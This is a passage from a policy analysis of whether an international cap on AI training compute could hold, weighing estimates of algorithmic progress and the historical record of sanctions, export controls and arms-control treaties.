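Several estimates fall near the faster of these rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that imply halving times of six to eight months. One of them, a gain of about threefold a year, comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which bases it on the falling price of running models, adjusted for competition and cheaper hardware. It is therefore only an indirect guide to training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

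Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This includes improvements in post-training, the further training that turns a basic model into a useful one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares models that reached the same capability at different times and estimates that the compute needed halves every two months.

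| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain after three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 27 times | 25 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 times | 8 times | 40 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 times | 216 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1,000 times | 12 months |
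| MIRI | 60 times | 216,000 times | 7 months |

None of these numbers is reliable enough to plan a treaty around on its own. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly gains of 2 to 400 times when it compared models directly, and described its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's figure measures how efficiently developers can match a capability that others have already reached. Reaching a new one may be harder, because there is no stronger model to copy.

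### Would a cap slow its own decay?

All these estimates come from a period when companies were increasing training compute for the largest models about fivefold a year. Under a cap, better methods might arrive more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ones that became more useful as compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without more compute.

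This would help a cap keep working, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for modern models are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that much of the progress came from better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap, partly by generating it with existing models. In one early example of distillation, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. MIRI's draft would let people go on using models trained above the cap, so developers could use them to train smaller ones unless the agreement also restricted training data.

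AI-accelerated research would have the opposite effect. If it doubled the speed at which methods improve, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the gain over three years would rise from 27-fold to 729-fold. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic was in the overall improvement of its models, so it does not show that algorithms alone improved twice as fast. A report by Phil Trammell, collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining research could limit the acceleration, even with millions of automated researchers.

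Research restrictions could slow the decay considerably if they worked. If they cut research to a tenth of its previous level, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take ten years instead of one. A cap would then lose only about 28% of its strength in three years. But the restrictions would achieve much less if AI systems could do the remaining research as well as the experts who had left.

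Governments could also keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel cut it whenever a model reaches a known level of capability with less compute than before. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, could perform that much computation in about four weeks. To keep the cap effective, governments would have to register ever smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

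### Training across many sites, and computing after training

Distributed training lets developers use chips at several sites for a single run, which makes small clusters more important. It is usually less efficient than using one large data centre, but a government that wanted to break a treaty might accept that. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. A rule that exempted every site below a certain size would therefore leave a gap, and inspectors would have to check the connections between sites as well as the chips at each site.

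A cap on training also does not cover the computing used to run a model afterwards. Many recent models give better answers when they use more computing power to work through a problem. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks this kind of reasoning brought as large an improvement as the transformer did. An operator can also run many copies of a model at once. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

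Post-training can also blur the limit. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. MIRI's draft covers this with a separate limit on further training of existing models. Neither limit would stop someone from running a permitted model on a million chips. To control that, an agreement would have to monitor the everyday work of every large data centre, including those that never train a model.

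## Do sanctions stop governments from pursuing a technology?

Sanctions have seldom made a government abandon a weapons programme it had already begun, though the threat of them has probably kept others from starting. This distinction matters for AI because the United States and China began scaling long ago. Finding a secret data centre achieves little if the government that built it would rather accept sanctions than close it.

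### How often sanctions succeed

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the best-known count of sanctions outcomes, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 and judged about a third of them successful. The 1990 edition, which covered 115 cases, scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sender wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A partly successful outcome to which sanctions made a modest contribution scored 3 × 3, so it counted as a success.

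In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes in that edition. He counted a case as a success only if the target made a significant concession after the threat or use of sanctions, and no other explanation was more convincing.

| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigeria's defeat of Biafra |
| The target conceded nothing important | 8 | Egypt's refusal to give up control of the Suez Canal |
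| The dispute was commercial | 6 | An American quarrel with Chile over copper prices |
| The evidence is inconclusive | 3 | South African pressure on Lesotho |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | South Korea's cancellation of a nuclear plant |

Pape counted five successes among the 115 cases, or 4%. The rate rises to 6% without the 30 cases he thought did not belong in the data. Three of the five successes concerned what he calls trivial issues, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners.

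Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, objected that her team had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, while Pape asked whether sanctions caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). His question is the right one for a government that hopes to use sanctions instead of force, but Elliott's is more useful to a government that would combine sanctions with inspections and diplomacy, as most proposals for limiting AI do.

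Harsher sanctions did not clearly work better. In Pape's data, eight targets lost at least 4.6% of their national income, and only one of those cases was a clear success. Iraq lost 48% and still did not give in. Pape thinks that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as their country's cause, and that governments find substitutes for missing goods and shift the hardship onto people with little power. But governments probably save their harshest sanctions for the most stubborn targets, which would make harsh sanctions look less effective than they are.

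A larger dataset is more favourable to sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the sender only made a threat. The success rate depends on what counts as success and how one treats the 388 cases with no known outcome.

| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
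|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |

Nearly half of these cases are trade disputes, which Pape excludes, so the figures do not refute his. On the stricter definition, sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases when several countries imposed them together and in 31% when one country acted alone. This supports the case for a coalition, although governments may also find it easier to act together when the demand is modest.

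Sanctions on a single industry may do worse than average. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions but about 20% for most targeted sanctions. Drezner (2026), in *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, calls the record across five datasets mixed. These averages are weak evidence about AI, since a government will release six prisoners far more readily than it will give up a technology it thinks will decide the balance of power.

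### Threats that leave nothing to count

Suppose 100 governments would like to build a forbidden weapon, and a powerful trading partner credibly threatens to punish any that try. The threat deters 80 of them. The other 20 go ahead because they want the weapon badly or trade little with that partner, and sanctions then stop two of them. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 10%, although the policy had stopped 82 of the 100 governments.

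Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains why targets should often give in before sanctions are imposed. Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that would eventually give in does better to do so before they begin. Most of the cases in which sanctions are imposed therefore involve targets that are unlikely to give in. The 1990 data from Hufbauer and his colleagues contained only five cases that ended at the threat stage.

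Threats over security often happen in private, so Drezner tested the idea on 195 disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where American law made the threat public. The United States imposed no sanctions in 69% of them.

| Dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 | 5 of 15 |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 | 0 of 7 |
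| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Governments care more about their security than about a rule on fishing nets, but Drezner argues that higher stakes would lower the success rate of both threats and imposed sanctions without changing which works better. That seems right, but it implies that fewer than two-thirds of threats over AI would succeed.

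Drezner's theory gives another reason to doubt that sanctions would work on China. Two governments that expect to clash again may refuse a bargain that would otherwise suit both, because each fears that a concession now will weaken it in the next dispute. The United States and China fit this description well. Drezner expects long deadlocks in such cases, with the sanctions still in place.

### What nuclear sanctions deterred

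The closest precedent for penalising countries that pursue a technology is American policy on nuclear weapons. Until the 1970s the United States often opposed new nuclear programmes but did not consistently punish them. India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed Congress, which then passed a series of laws imposing conditional sanctions. The Symington Amendment of 1976 and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 required the government to cut off aid to countries that traded in certain technologies for making bomb material. The president could waive the penalty in some circumstances, but now had to justify doing so.

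Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether the threat of sanctions worked. He used statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, his own dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He predicted that after the United States passed its sanctions laws, the countries that depended on it most, through trade, aid and the presence of American troops, would become less likely to start nuclear programmes.

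The data supported the prediction. According to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards. Those few were mostly isolated governments with little to lose from American sanctions.

Sanctions were much less effective once a programme existed. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, finds that they halted only 3 of 22 programmes (14%). His theory predicts this, because the countries most vulnerable to sanctions had already been deterred from starting one. He thinks imposed sanctions can still work if a government underestimated how likely they were or how much they would hurt.

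The main difficulty is that much else changed in the 1970s. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's book, Julia Macdonald points out that the countries exporting nuclear technology also began to restrict their sales. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to stop the bomb from spreading and worked with Washington to do so. Matthew Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may pick up effects of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

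Miller's result is still better evidence than a simple fall in the number of programmes. If export restrictions or the treaty explained the whole decline, it should not depend so much on a country's ties to the United States. He also found a similar pattern whether or not he accounted for treaty membership. The effect of threatened sanctions is harder to separate from that of Soviet help. This matters for AI because Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, while limiting AI today would also require the two leading AI powers to restrain themselves.

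### South Korea and Pakistan

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. He planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States and Canada threatened to withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power programme, and American officials warned that the alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976.

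South Korea is one of Pape's five successes, although he calls the causes quite unclear. It is also one of the few cases in the older data that ended with a threat, and the estimated cost to its economy was zero. The new laws did not cause this success, because Congress passed the Symington Amendment a few months later. South Korea relied on American soldiers for its defence against the North, and it had started its programme before it had much reason to expect punishment.

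Taiwan depended on the United States almost as much, but Pape counts the case as a failure because Taiwan kept reprocessing fuel after promising to stop. Miller counts it as a success because American pressure eventually ended the programme. Sanctions could not achieve this until 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of the violation.

Pakistan had a stronger motive than either and was less dependent on the United States. It began its nuclear weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and it bought much of its equipment from European companies. The United States cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets more than it wanted to stop the programme. Congress allowed a waiver, large-scale aid resumed while the nuclear work continued, and Pakistan tested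 its weapons in 1998.

Coe explains that the aid gave Pakistan no reason to stop because its leaders expected it either way. A penalty for AI scaling could fail in the same way. A government that needs a violator's minerals, markets or military bases will be tempted to waive the penalty, even if the law makes it automatic.

North Korea's success in building nuclear weapons is harder to explain. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, find that theories based on a country's security, access to technology or type of government predicted it poorly. Theories about North Korea's economic isolation and hostile relations with the United States did better, but did not fully explain it.

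### What the chip controls have done

Pape would call the American chip controls a strategic embargo, which aims to slow a rival's military progress, rather than a sanction. Drezner says in EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024) that the West's Cold War restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet Union came with no real demand. The chip controls do not require Beijing to train smaller models, so its failure to do so is not evidence of whether they work. The better test is how far they have slowed China down.

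Sanctions seem to have a large effect on computing power. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China had 15%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total AI cluster performance, and China may hide more of its clusters than other countries do. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

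Smuggling supplies some of the chips that export controls block. Grunewald and Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is under 1% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents in the world today. But if those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

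Sanctions have had a much smaller effect on the capability of Chinese models than on China's computing power. China had a fifth of the computing power of the United States, but Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months.

A simple model shows why this is possible. Suppose the leader uses five times as much training compute each year and better methods make that compute three times as effective, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. The follower knows the same methods but has only 1/*k* of the leader's compute. Its lag in months is then

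12 × log *k* / log 15.

| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | 7 months |
| 1/10 | 10 months |
| 1/20 | 13 months |
| 1/225 | 24 months |

The first row matches Epoch AI's estimate, but partly by luck, because a country's total computing power poorly predicts the size of its largest training run. Halving the follower's compute adds only three months to its lag. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. If methods spread freely, achieving that with chip controls alone would require holding China to between 1/15 and 1/225 of American compute. The lead could be easier to extend if distillation also became harder.

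The lag doesn't measure what the controls achieved, either, because American companies would probably have led without them, and nobody knows by how much. Gaps in the rules also weakened some early effects. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls and Washington banned a year later. But comparing only the best models misses some of the damage, because a company short of chips also runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, even if its best model is nearly as good.

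For a government that wants to limit scaling, China's total computing power matters more than how far it trails the United States. If Huawei's 200,000 chips were each 80% as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 18 days and would pass MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ in under five hours. Although export controls can keep China behind the United States, they cannot keep it below a cap that low.

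### Did the controls make China self-sufficient sooner?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang is not a neutral judge, because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but the mechanism he describes is real. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's slower chips, which also had worse software, until the controls forced them to. Their money and engineers then helped Huawei improve.

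China wanted its own chip industry independently of American sanctions. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 it set a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand from domestic factories by 2025, which it missed by a wide margin. Export controls also limit what Chinese factories can make, because the factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and have faced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory since December 2024.

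The controls have raised demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to produce. The second effect seems larger so far, since Huawei's output is far behind Nvidia's. This could change within several years if China learns to make the machines and memory it lacks. The most plausible version of Huang's claim is therefore that the controls hold China back now but somewhat reduce American leverage later.

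Some of that leverage may already be gone. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell again. A threat to withhold chips is much weaker when the target's government is already discouraging companies from buying them to protect its own manufacturers.

### China's rare-earth controls

The target of sanctions can also force the sender to decide whether to give in, as China showed in 2025, though sanctions studies usually treat that decision as the target's. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics, and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets.

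On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Shipments fell sharply, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets. Washington retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed at talks in London to speed up its licences. In mid-July Washington also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which it had stopped in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the deal on magnets.

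The second round was about export controls themselves. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded on 9 October with controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed a truce that suspended the US ownership rule and China's October controls for a year.

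China also put pressure on an American ally. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factory in China. European carmakers warned that they would have to halt production. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control. A coalition that relied on Dutch lithography machines would have to expect similar pressure from China.

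China obtained only minor concessions from the United States: the suspension of a new rule and renewed access to a weak chip. Washington kept its main controls on advanced chips in 2025 and tightened them again with the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. This outcome fits Pape's prediction that sanctions work best on minor issues. However, the United States may now have to weigh each new restriction on China's AI industry against the risk of a magnet shortage.

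### When a government would give way

The cases suggest a more exact version of the penalty rule in the two-country example. Let *V* be what a government expects to gain from a technology, *C* the total cost of developing it, and *f* the fraction of that cost already paid. Let *L* be the loss that sanctions would cause. The government thinks it will face them with probability *p* if it continues and with probability *r* even if it stops. Stopping is better when

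(*p* − *r*)*L* > *V* − (1 − *f*)*C*.

If *V* = 10, *C* = 4, *L* = 8, *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, the left side is 6.4 and the right side is 6 before the programme starts, so the threat deters the government. Once the government has paid half the cost, the right side rises to 8 and the same threat fails. This is one reason sanctions were better at deterring new nuclear programmes than at stopping existing ones.

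The loss *L* is high when the target depends on the sender and has few other suppliers. An early threat keeps *f* low. A clear demand and credible relief keep *r* well below *p*, because the target has to know how to avoid the penalty and believe that the sender will keep its word. If *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example, the left side falls to 4.8, and the threat no longer deters even a new programme.

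Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that American governments have neglected sanctions relief. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons after the first Gulf War but remained under severe sanctions, and the United States later invaded it. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader. In 2018 the Trump administration left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. Miller recommends lifting sanctions promptly and consulting Congress more closely, so that the next president is less likely to undo the agreement.

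Rewards might also persuade governments to stop pursuing a technology. Miller found them less effective than sanctions, but Coe objects that a payment for stopping affects a government's choice as much as an equally large and believable penalty for continuing.

| Condition | China | A Gulf state | The United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the sender | Partly, for the best chips | Heavily, for chips and security | On China for rare earths and on allies for chips |
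| Has few other suppliers | Not entirely, given Huawei, smuggling and rented chips | Mostly, since Huawei has few chips to export | Yes, for several years |
| Receives the threat early | No | Yes, for data centres not yet built | No |
| Faces a clear demand to limit AI | No | No, though demands about China were clear | No |
| Can expect relief | Not by limiting AI | Yes, through chip licences | Only in disputes over trade |

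China fails most of these tests. Its companies have already paid for much of what they need to scale, and its leaders expect a long rivalry with the United States. The chip controls apply regardless of the size of the models China trains, so *p* and *r* are almost equal and the left side of the rule is close to zero. A clear offer of sanctions relief would correct that, but *V* would remain very large because the government sees AI as a source of national power. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect that sanctions alone would make it stop.

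A country such as the United Arab Emirates is a much more promising target. It needs American chips for data centres that are still being built, and it has already changed its suppliers to get them. Washington could make the export licences for those chips conditional on a limit on the size of training runs. The threat to withhold licences would be least believable where American companies had the most to sell, since they would press their government to approve the licences anyway.

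The United States has been the target of sanctions pressure more often than any other country, in 103 cases by Morgan and colleagues' count. It can resist that pressure, as it did when Arab states cut off its oil in 1973 and it refused to change its policy towards Israel, at an estimated cost of 0.4% of national income. It gave way to China in the rare-earth dispute, but China was only asking it to suspend a regulation. A demand to stop training frontier models would threaten the country's most valuable companies and what many American officials regard as a military advantage. Taiwan and South Korea, which supply its chips, could do it more harm than China can, but they are unlikely to sanction the country that protects them.

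## Do treaties and voluntary commitments change what states do?

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but that is weak evidence that the treaties changed anything. Suppose 50 states must decide whether to join a ban on some weapon. Forty don't want the weapon. Five want it, but not enough to break a public promise. The last five want it badly and refuse to sign. The other 45 join and comply, while the five outsiders build the weapon. Judged by its members' compliance, the ban looks like a complete success, although it changed the conduct of only five states.

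Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that most regulatory treaties owe their good compliance record to this kind of selection. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and they think few treaties are deep. SALT II, the American-Soviet agreement of 1979, cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, roughly as both sides had planned. Even with the Montreal Protocol, most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification.

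They also explain why deep treaties are rare, using a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. If one breaks an agreement to cut tariffs, the other raises its own again for a while. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, so they require the threat of longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A pledge to test AI models before release is like the 5% cut. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be much deeper, so a good record on today's pledges would not show that countries would obey the ban.

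The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of MIRI's precedents for a low cap, was deep, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

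### Did states change before they signed?

The best-known test of selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Members that accept the article agree not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted it restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not.

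The promise itself may explain little of that gap. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. During those years they already behaved like countries that had signed. After adjusting for unmeasured differences between signatories and non-signatories, she concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

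Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them. They are right about the logic, and the timing is also weaker evidence against the treaty having an effect than it looks. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions, so some may have removed them in order to sign. A government that expected to join an AI agreement might likewise cancel a data centre before the agreement existed.

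The same problem affects the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members renounce nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to correct for selection by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a state had a 6.65% chance of pursuing the bomb each year outside the treaty and a 1.14% chance inside it. Over ten years, those chances compound to about 50% and 11%.

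Governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so even this comparison may have matched states whose interest differed. The NPT also has inspectors, and after the 1970s American sanctions threatened many states that might have cheated, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of the promise itself. But selection cannot fully explain how states behave under a treaty that lasts decades. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, points out that renouncing the bomb is risky for every state, because none can predict its future security. A leader who has no interest in the bomb may sign, and a successor who wants it then has to expel inspectors or withdraw, which would alert everyone. An AI treaty could constrain later leaders in the same way.

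### What 224 studies found

The broadest review of whether treaties work, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

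Treaties on trade and finance had consistently good results. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for ignoring them.

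In treaties outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the two-country example, in which better monitoring achieves little if the penalty is close to zero. But states may accept enforcement clauses mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case that intention would explain the apparent benefit.

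Two other findings are more encouraging for an agreement led by the United States and China. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries did better, and studies found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change what governments consider normal.

The review is a poor guide to arms control because it covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT, the INF Treaty, START and every other agreement between Washington and Moscow alone. Statistical studies also need many countries and an outcome they can measure every year, while an arms treaty may matter because it prevented a single arms race. Failing to find an effect does not show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that researchers have not studied many of these treaties rigorously enough.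 The finding that finance treaties succeed needs the same caution, since the IMF commitment is one of them.

### Germ weapons and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

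The Soviet Union began a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme at the same time as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, describes a secret network of more than 40 sites centred on an organisation called Biopreparat. Chas (2022) writes that the Soviet military mass-produced virulent smallpox, and that the full extent of the programme became known only after Alibek and another senior insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected. The Federation of American Scientists notes that when Pasechnik left in 1989, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

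There had been a visible warning in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US government suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the plant.

Domestic motives explain most of what each superpower did. The United States had given up germ weapons before the convention because it had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap substitute. Foreign criticism of its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam made renunciation more attractive. In the Soviet Union, foreign opinion gave officials a reason to hide their germ weapons programme but did not make them stop it. People who worked on it later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet sites.

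The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them all under inspection, with the United States finishing last, in July 2023. Selection played a part here too, because Congress had ordered the destruction of much of the American stockpile in 1985, and Moscow and Washington had agreed to deep cuts in 1990. The convention added deadlines, common rules and proof that the other side was keeping pace. Outside money also helped, as Western governments paid part of the cost of Russia's destruction plants.

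Syria shows the limits of inspections without a reliable penalty. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a weak penalty for a government fighting for survival.

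Besides inspections, the chemical and biological weapons conventions differ in how easily states can hide what they ban. Chemical stockpiles fill warehouses, but a state can hide a biological weapons programme inside a vaccine factory. In this respect, large training runs resemble chemical stockpiles, while research on better algorithms is closer to a biological weapons programme.

In both cases, the great powers thought they could do without the weapon because they kept their nuclear arsenals. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, know of no clear case in which great powers held back a potent military technology without a substitute. If governments come to see frontier AI as a potent military technology with no substitute, both conventions are too optimistic as precedents.

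### Nuclear tests and edited babies

Some promises have lasted without legal force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, have not signed. Yet by the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

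The United States gave up little by stopping nuclear tests. It had already conducted more than 1,000, and it could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Congress imposed the first pause in 1992, before there was a treaty to sign. China had conducted only 45 tests and had more to learn from another. But if China tested again, the United States and Russia might also resume, so it has a reason to refrain regardless of how testing would affect its reputation abroad.

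Foreign opinion mattered more in France. When President Chirac announced a last series of eight nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1995, the reaction included riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine. France stopped after six. It had promised to sign the test ban afterwards anyway, so the protests probably shortened the series but did not cause France to give up testing.

Nuclear tests are also hard to hide, which helps the norm against testing hold. A worldwide network of sensors detected North Korea's first explosion in 2006, although it was smaller than a kiloton. Very small tests are harder to detect, and the United States has accused both Russia and China of conducting them. Such suspicions can weaken a norm that depends on mutual restraint, even without proof. In October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His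 energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

China's rules on gene editing are better evidence that foreign opinion can influence a state. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade this but carried no clear criminal penalty. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, first praised the work, then deleted its article as condemnation spread. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019. Since March 2021, anyone in China who implants an edited embryo can, in serious cases, be imprisoned for up to seven years.

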